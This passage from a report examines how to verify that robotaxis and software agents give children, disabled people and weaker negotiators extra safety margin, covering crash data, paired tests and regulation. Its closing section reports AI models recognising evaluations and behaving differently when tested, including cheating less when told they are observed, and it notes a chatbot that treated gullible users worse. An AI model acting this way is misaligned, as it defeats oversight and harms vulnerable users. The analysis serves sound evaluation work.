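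This may change if people come to trust automated vehicles more. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a Chinese survey of 589 people, which found that those with more trust in automated vehicles were more willing to cross in front of them. Most cars also still have human drivers, so someone who steps out in front of a robotaxi risks being hit by a distracted driver in the next lane. Millard-Ball's prediction was about streets where nearly every car is automated, and no city has tested it yet.

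Today's robotaxis do not always give way either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that a journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco.

The clearest cases of people exploiting a self-driving car's caution have harmed passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and threatened to kill the three people inside, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). A taxi driver could have driven away, but the Waymo did not move because a person was close to it. The Washington Post (2024) interviewed four passengers, three of them women, who had been harassed or felt threatened when people followed, blocked or tried to enter their cars. In these cases, the passengers were the less capable party, and the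 car's caution protected the people threatening them.

### Making cautious cars harder to exploit

Social norms may be enough to deter people from stepping out in front of cars while doing so remains unusual, but they could weaken if people see others do it safely. Cities could also fine people for crossing illegally, though California relaxed enforcement of its jaywalking laws in 2023. Supporters of that change had presented data showing racial bias in police citations, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *The Waymo Problem*.

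Millard-Ball suggests that cities could either put up fences and remove crossings to keep traffic moving, or give busy streets to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the area. Fences shift the burden of the cars' caution to pedestrians, who have to walk farther. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) notes that people who wait longer tend to accept shorter gaps in traffic, so fences could also make crossing more dangerous.

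Another approach is to make the car less predictable. In Soni and Fox's model, the car usually becomes more likely to slow down as it approaches a pedestrian, but there is always some chance that it won't give way. With the figures in the table, a chance of just over 1 in 100,000 would make waiting the better choice for the pedestrian. Soni and Fox suggest that the car could come uncomfortably close instead of threatening a collision. But a six-year-old doesn't calculate such odds, and a near miss could make a frail person fall. The model also makes the stronger side less likely to yield, which is the opposite of giving weaker people extra room.

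Geisslinger and colleagues give less weight to the risk that rule-breakers face. This has a similar weakness, because it can deter only people who know about it.

Waymo has made its cars more assertive. A company director told the Wall Street Journal that this was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). The article also describes a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front, while he was still on the crossing. The change probably saves passengers time, but pedestrians bear some of the burden.

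### Injuries from sudden braking

A car that brakes hard for a child can hurt the person inside. Sudden braking or swerving caused at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, according to workplace safety records obtained by TechCrunch and described in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026). One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver was off work for 175 days.

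Some of the hard braking protected no one. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that some cars braked for no clear reason, or for debris that did not exist. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that there were few injuries for the millions of miles it had tested. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, and that some happened in modified cars rather than the ones that carry passengers.

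Robotaxis probably still meet the European expert group's condition that protecting one group must not raise total harm to another above its current level, but injuries from hard braking may not be negligible. A Waymo contractor reported 11 in 2025. If its drivers covered 10 million miles that year, which is only a guess, the rate would be 110 injuries per 100 million miles. By Waymo's own benchmark, its driverless cars prevent about 160 sideswipes and junction crashes with injuries per 100 million miles. The actual test mileage could be much higher, and test software may brake more harshly than the software passengers use. To settle the matter, companies would have to count passengers hurt in hard stops without a collision, because crash figures leave them out.

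Slowing down earlier would avoid some of these injuries. A car braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 17 m to stop from 30 km/h but 48 m from 50 km/h, so the slower car has to brake hard less often.

Braking for pedestrians can also lead to crashes from behind, but the added harm looks fairly small. In the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, six cars were hit from behind while giving way. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period, and by its benchmark it prevents about 32 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance. Even if a human driver would have avoided all six crashes, they would offset less than a fifth of that benefit. But caution may have contributed to some of the other 42 rear-end crashes.

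Motorcyclists risk worse injuries than people in cars when the car ahead stops suddenly. In May 2024, US regulators began investigating Zoox after two reports of motorcycles running into the back of its cars, according to The Washington Times (2024). Without mileage data from Zoox, nobody can tell whether its cars endanger motorcyclists more than human drivers do.

### Stalled cars and emergency services

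Stopping is often the safest thing for one self-driving car to do when its software can't handle a situation, but it can be dangerous if the car blocks an ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, reports that Austin officials said Waymos had obstructed emergency crews, including during the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Many Waymos also froze during a power cut across San Francisco in December 2025. Cars that run the same software can all stop at once for the same reason, unlike a single human driver who panics at a dark junction. Hoodline (2026) reports a case in which people had to move 64 vehicles.

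Robotaxis take up emergency workers' time in other ways. San Francisco police often have to help with stalled cars, and Waymo staff have asked for welfare checks on passengers who would not get out, some of them drunk and asleep. Bloomberg's *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 incidents involving sleeping passengers or emergencies during rides in 2025. Waymo told CNN that problems affect a tiny fraction of its rides and that it has more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers.

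Nobody has published how many minutes of delay these incidents caused or whether they harmed any patients. If regulators applied the European condition only to road users, they would miss harm to someone waiting at home for an ambulance. To detect it, they would need to measure emergency response times as well as crashes.

### When people choose another way to travel

Caution that makes robotaxis slower could increase total harm if passengers switch to something more dangerous. Streetsblog NYC (2026) describes public transport as 95% safer than travelling by car. Suppose a mile of driving carries 20 units of risk, a mile on public transport 1, and a mile in a robotaxi 4. If extra caution cuts the robotaxi's risk to 3.6, total risk still rises if more than about 2.4% of its passengers switch to driving themselves. If those passengers switch to public transport instead, total risk falls further.

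The experts Streetsblog NYC quotes worry more about the opposite effect, in which convenient robotaxis draw people away from public transport. In this example, each mile moved from a train to a robotaxi adds 3 units of risk and each mile moved from a private car removes 16, so total risk rises only if more than five train miles move for every car mile. Both effects are predictions, and nobody has measured how extra caution changes people's choices. A regulator that compares only injuries per mile would miss both.

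### Costs to the people whom caution protects

A cautious car can delay a pedestrian it is meant to help. If it slows but doesn't stop, a pedestrian waiting for a full stop has to stay at the kerb. In the survey of 153 people, adding a display that communicates with pedestrians reduced the share who would wait for a full stop from 41% to 30%, but a blind pedestrian would need a sound instead.

Where a car stops also matters, because a stationary car can be safe for its passengers and still force a cyclist into traffic. Maxwell describes a lawsuit by a cyclist who says she suffered brain and spinal injuries in a collision with Waymos that were blocking a cycle lane.

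In online markets, protecting vulnerable customers can give businesses a reason to avoid them. Suppose only vulnerable customers may cancel a purchase, one in ten of them does so, and each cancellation costs the shop €30. Selling to them costs an extra €3 on average, so the shop's software agent might charge them more or refuse to sell to them. Keeping confidential who has the right until they use it would make them harder to single out and spread the cost across all customers. If a tenth of customers had the right, the shop could cover the cost by adding 30 cents to every sale.

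## How could the extra margin be verified?

Crash statistics can show that automated cars injure fewer pedestrians overall, but they can't yet show whether the cars take enough care around children or wheelchair users. Measuring how a car drives near these people, or what deals a software agent makes with less capable parties, takes far less data. Verifying an extra margin requires showing that the agent behaves differently around less capable parties, that the difference is large enough, that it reduces harm, and that it continues when nobody is testing.

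| What someone must show | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves differently | Paired tests, and records from matched situations | An agent that is very careful with everyone shows no difference |
| The difference is large enough | Stopping distances, dummy tests and formal verification | The answer depends on assumptions about people and sensors |
| It reduces harm | Injuries or losses in each group | Small groups have too few crashes |
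| It continues outside the test | Data from ordinary use, audits and incident reports | Companies hold most of the data |

A tester should check whether a child gets enough room before checking whether an adult gets less, because a difference in behaviour doesn't always mean the child is safer. Suppose one car passes adults at 1 metre and children at 1.5 metres, while another passes everyone at 2 metres because it assumes that anyone might be vulnerable. A child is safer beside the second car, even though it treats children and adults the same.

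### Measuring distance, speed and time

The simplest measure of a car's margin is the distance it leaves when it passes someone. When the car is heading towards a person, a tester can also calculate the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian 12.5 m ahead has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

Time to collision can mislead if nobody reports the speed as well. A car travelling at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian 12.5 m ahead has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, and so does a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 20.8 m ahead. If both cars take one second to react and then brake at 7 metres per second squared, the slower one hits the pedestrian at 12 km/h and the faster one at 35 km/h. On the pooled curve from Hussain and colleagues, the risk of death is about 1% at 12 km/h and 8% at 35 km/h.

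Approach speed near a blocked view is probably the most useful measurement for protecting children, because it can be taken without a child present. An observer can record the speed of every automated car that passes a parked van and compare it with the limit that Graubohm and colleagues calculated for blocked views, such as 24 km/h at a distance of 10 m.

Comparisons between groups need matched situations. Suppose a car drives at 28 km/h on school streets and 45 km/h on main roads, whoever is there. If 80% of the children it meets are on school streets, but 20% of the adults, it will pass children at an average of 31 km/h and adults at 42 km/h. The car seems to slow down for children, although it gives them no extra margin. A fair comparison would use the same street, speed limit and time of day, with similar oncoming traffic.

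A car's own log is also a poor source for this comparison, because it contains only the people the software detected. If the car drove close to a child it had missed or labelled as an adult, the log would not count that as a close pass to a child. A city could avoid this problem by filming some streets itself and having people label a sample of the footage. It would have to film many passes, because children and wheelchair users are a small share of pedestrians.

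### Changing only who is there

In a *paired test*, the tester runs the same situation twice and changes only one thing. For example, a car might approach a parked van at 30 km/h while an adult dummy steps out from behind it. The tester then repeats the run with a child dummy and with a dummy in a wheelchair, keeping each dummy's starting point and speed the same. If the child dummy also moved faster, the tester couldn't tell whether the car had responded to a child or to a fast-moving object. A separate set of runs should use each person's realistic speed, because that determines whether the margin is large enough.

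Paired tests need surprisingly few runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

pairs, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two runs in each pair. If the differences in passing distance have a standard deviation of 30 cm, about 71 pairs are enough to detect an extra 10 cm. Injury statistics would need hundreds of millions of miles to reveal anything about the same group.

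With software agents, the pair could be the same negotiation with a strong and a weak counterpart. Comparing only the final prices would be misleading, because a weak seller's agent usually gets a lower price by bargaining badly, as Haiku did in Project Deal, even if the buyer's agent treats both sellers the same. The price could also be lower even if the buyer's agent made a real concession.

A tester can script the seller's messages and change only a cue about her, such as a remark that she has never sold a car before. The tester can then compare the two versions by what the buyer's agent offers next, whether it invents a competing seller, and whether it mentions her right to cancel. If the differences between paired offers have a standard deviation of €400, detecting an average difference of €100 takes about 125 pairs. Some runs should still use a real weak agent, because a script cannot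 make the mistakes that a strong agent might exploit.

A scripted test should also check whether the agent treats weaker parties worse. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained behaved worse towards users who seemed gullible, so an agent that reacts strongly to signs of weakness may be exploiting the weaker party. The test's designers have to decide beforehand which changes in behaviour count as protection, and a lower offer or a refusal to deal would not count.

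### Crash tests with dummies

Car safety organisations already run tests that could become paired tests. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, reorganised its tests for 2026 into four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. Its crash avoidance tests use soft dummies of an adult pedestrian, a child, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. In a long-standing test, the child dummy comes out from behind parked cars at only 5 km/h.

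Regulators require tests for fewer kinds of road users. UN Regulation 152, the international rule on emergency braking in cars and vans, covers pedestrians and, in its later versions, cyclists. The 2024 American rule requires cars to brake for adult and child pedestrian dummies, including adults in the dark, but includes no cyclist test.

None of these standard sets includes a wheelchair user, or someone with a walking frame or white cane. They also lack a toddler, who is much shorter than the child dummy, and a person lying in the road, like the woman the Cruise car dragged. A car with excellent results could still fail to recognise any of these people.

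The tests mainly measure whether a car avoids a collision or reduces its speed before one. A car can do well by braking hard at the last moment, which gives the child no extra room and is likely to frighten her. Carmakers also know most of the scenarios in advance and can tune their software to them. A tester could counter this by randomly varying the clothing, lighting and starting point, and by adding unannounced scenarios.

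A few successful runs are also weak evidence of reliability. If a car stops for the child dummy in 10 runs out of 10, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure, and the result applies only to scenes like those in the test.

### Checking every path before driving it

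Testers cannot try every scene, so some researchers have the car check its own plan mathematically while it drives. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues described such a method in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). In every planning cycle, the software does the following:

1. It calculates each road user's reachable set, meaning everywhere they could get to in the next few seconds without breaking a traffic rule.
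2. It adds an emergency manoeuvre to the start of its planned path, such as braking to a stop in its lane.
3. It accepts the plan only if the car stays clear of every reachable set throughout. Otherwise it carries out the last emergency manoeuvre that passed the check.

The car therefore always has a way out it has already checked. The check covers everything the other person could do within the assumptions, not just the path they are most likely to take.

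The proof guarantees safety only if those assumptions are true. Suppose a person is standing 3 m from the car's path, and the car will be past them in 1.5 seconds. If the software assumes a top speed of 1.6 m/s, which is reasonable for a walking adult, it calculates that the person can cover only 2.4 m and approves the plan. But a child running at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) would cover 4.2 m in that time and could end up in front of the car.

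The check depends just as much on the assumption that people obey traffic rules. When someone visibly breaks a rule, the software can stop assuming that they will obey it, but by then a child may already be in the road. The check also leaves out anyone the sensors have missed, unless the software assumes that there could be a person behind every obstacle. And it assumes that the brakes work as expected on the road surface.

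Online verification could still make an extra margin easier to audit. A regulator could require the software to assume that anyone not clearly recognised as an adult might run into the road at 10 km/h. An auditor would then check that the software used this speed and that every plan passed verification with it, instead of trying to infer the margin from thousands of drives. The regulator would have to accept slower traffic on narrow streets.

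### What crash counts can show about small groups

Neither careful driving nor a mathematical proof guarantees fewer injuries, so someone also has to count the injuries. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes, while its benchmark implied 93 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo does not publish the figures for children. If 10% of the benchmark crashes involved children, human drivers would have had about 9.3 such crashes.

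Suppose that Waymo's cars had none. When crashes happen independently and the expected number is m, the chance of seeing none is

P(0) = e^(−m)

This chance falls to 5% when m is 3.0. With no crashes, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the true expected number is at most 3.0, or 32% of the human rate. Zero crashes would show a reduction of at least 68%, which is useful but much less than the 100% calculated from the raw count alone. A two-sided interval, which Waymo normally uses, would lower the minimum reduction to 60%.

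Extra miles improve the result slowly. In the data that Waymo released up to March 2026, the expected number of pedestrian crashes was 81, and zero crashes with children would have shown a reduction of at least 63%. Another 51 million miles raised that minimum by only five percentage points.

The evidence is much weaker if the groups are smaller or if there is a single crash. The shares below are assumptions, and the results are one-sided 95% confidence limits.

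| Group's share of pedestrian crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Result if the cars had none | Result if the cars had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 | At least 68% below the human rate | At least 49% below |
| 5% | 4.7 | At least 36% below | Possibly no better than humans |
| 1% | 0.9 | Possibly 3 times the human rate | Possibly 5 times |

For a group involved in 1% of the crashes, perhaps wheelchair users, a record of zero crashes would be almost no evidence of safety. Human drivers would have had a 39% chance of the same record over the same distance. Waymo would need about 870 million miles without a crash involving this group to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers, and twice as many to show that they had halved the risk.

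Waymo's cars have already injured a child, the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. If she was the only one, the data would show a reduction in children's risk of at least 49% with a 10% share, but possibly no reduction with a 5% share. Even if the cars had cut children's risk by the same 93% as for pedestrians overall, the chance of at least one such crash would have been nearly half, so her crash is not evidence that children benefit less.

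More data on human drivers would hardly help. Waymo points out that once the human benchmark covers enough miles, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller set of automated miles. But researchers still need better figures on each group's share of human drivers' crashes, because the whole calculation depends on that share.

Software updates split the data further. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats every software release as a sudden change in the risk, which leaves few crashes for any one version in any one city. The proposed remedy is *partial pooling*, in which a group's estimate combines its own record with the average for all groups. In a simplified version of the model, the weight on the group's own record is

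Z = nτ² / (nτ² + 1)

where n is its number of crashes and τ measures how much the groups really differ. In Jang's data, which cover 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, the weights for whole cities were only 0.12 to 0.46.

Pooling makes sense for setting insurance prices, but it is risky for verifying that children are safe. If an analyst applied the same formula to groups of pedestrians, with one crash involving a child and τ at 0.5, only 20% of the estimate for children would come from their own record. The other 80% would come from the overall average, which mostly reflects adults. The analyst would largely be assuming that children benefit as much as adults, which is what the data were supposed to test.

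Developers can also estimate crash rates before a car has driven many miles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on test driving alone is impractical and instead simulates how often a car meets a hazard and overlooks it or notices it too late. The simulation takes the frequency of braking and other changes from recorded human driving. The paper's example counts a crash as serious only if the car is travelling faster than 15 metres per second (54 km/h), because it includes only crashes between four-wheeled vehicles. On the pooled curve, about 38% of pedestrians hit at that speed would die. A regulator using such a model for vulnerable road users would need a much lower threshold.

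### Safety cases and outside checks

No single method is enough to verify the extra margin, so a company can combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. To support the claim that a car protects children near parked vans, for example, it might cite logged speeds as evidence that the car slows to a speed from which it can stop, tests with child dummies as evidence that it detects children soon enough, and track tests as evidence that its brakes respond in time.

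This structure helps expose gaps. If the only detection tests used adults, the argument would fail at that step, however many miles the car had driven. A good safety case also includes the conditions that would disprove it. The company might agree in advance to reopen the case if a car passed a parked van above the calculated speed, or if an update changed how the software detects people. Waymo's school bus violations continued after its fix, which shows why these conditions matter.

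A company writes its own safety case, so it has an incentive to choose favourable evidence. An independent auditor should be able to pick the test scenes, run them without warning and compare the company's summary with the original recordings. The auditor is less independent if the company can switch to a more lenient one the next year. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and charging companies for the work.

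Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought of. According to Waymo, American operators must report even crashes with minor damage, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. But crash reports don't cover near misses, such as a car passing 40 cm from a cyclist. Regulators would learn more about the margin cars leave if companies also reported how often their cars came within, say, 1 metre of a cyclist or 1.5 seconds of a collision with a pedestrian, with separate figures for children.

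Reporting works less well for software agents, because people often don't know they got a bad deal. A marketplace could instead have an auditor review a random sample of completed deals. The auditor would look for losses and for false statements by the stronger agent, whether or not anyone had complained.

### The UN regulation and the British draft

International rules will soon require this kind of evidence for automated vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. The text for countries with prior approval is numbered 185,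 according to final edits listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

The rules require a safety case and a *safety management system*, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the text for self-certifying countries, manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on their performance after launch. CTV News reports that the vehicles must also record safety data and that the company's safety processes must undergo audits. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

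The general standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer could meet an overall standard like that with a car that protects adults very well and children less well, unless the authority asks for results by group. The authority could ask for those results as part of the required safety case.

The British government will use a Statement of Safety Principles to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads. It published a draft for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June. Under Principle 6, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should be considerate around people who are more at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people.

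The word "disproportionate" is open to broad interpretation. The European expert group's recommendation rules out the setting in the invented city that raised cyclists' injuries from 20 to 22, but under the British wording, a manufacturer might argue that this 10% increase is proportionate to the large fall in total injuries. The consultation document itself is stricter, saying that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety.

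The draft sets no numerical target. The government expects British fleets to be too small, in the short to medium term, to show with statistical significance whether they had met one. There would be even less data on children and wheelchair users. The government therefore proposes to judge vehicles mainly by their behaviour, and two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. This suits an extra margin, because an examiner can watch how a car approaches a child. But the draft doesn't say how much room or how low a speed counts as considerate, so examiners would need something more precise, such as a minimum passing distance and a set of paired tests.

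Principle 10 addresses a weakness in Waymo's benchmark. Under this principle, a company that compares its vehicles with human drivers should use data that represents British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate, so companies may have to compare individual manoeuvres instead.

The transport secretary must also publish a yearly report on how the vehicles perform. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the industry body ITS UK, supports the draft as a sound foundation. The government does not appear to have published a final version.

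### AI models that suspect a test

A test is useful only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and use their full pollution controls only during them. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a UK AISI figure reported in the Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

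A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it always would. Anthropic tried to determine whether this suspicion affected Mythos 5.2's behavior by examining the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43% of the conversations, awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

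Other experiments suggest that the effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed it for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

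In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the direction of the change depended on whether that information was correct.

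Paired tests are particularly vulnerable to agents that guess what is being tested, because a remark that a seller is inexperienced may reveal it. Suppose an agent offers inexperienced sellers €300 more whenever it guesses that the test is about fairness, and nothing extra otherwise. If it guesses this in 96% of runs, the tester will measure an average concession of €288, although inexperienced sellers would get nothing extra in ordinary use. In a test with 125 pairs, only about five would show how the agent normally behaves.

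Comparing two versions of a scene still removes some of the bias. If suspicion of a test makes the agent equally polite to everyone, the effect cancels out when the tester compares a weak counterpart with a strong one, but not if the agent becomes more generous only to the weak one. Testers can check for this by running each pair with and without obvious signs of a test, such as round numbers and made-up company names, and seeing whether the gap in how the agent treats the two counterparts changes.

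Data from ordinary use are better evidence, but someone has to collect and interpret them. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Auditors of an agent's deals should therefore rely mainly on what they can check without its reasoning, such as the price, the terms and the messages it sent.

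A marketplace could also experiment on real deals by randomly giving willing users a stronger or weaker agent, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, and compensating anyone who did worse. The agents would have less reason to suspect a test, because the goods and the people would be real.

Limits enforced outside the model are easier to verify than the model's tendency to behave well. If a payment system is supposed to refuse every purchase above €500, a tester can submit one for €501 and see whether it goes through, and the result doesn't depend on whether the agent detects the test.
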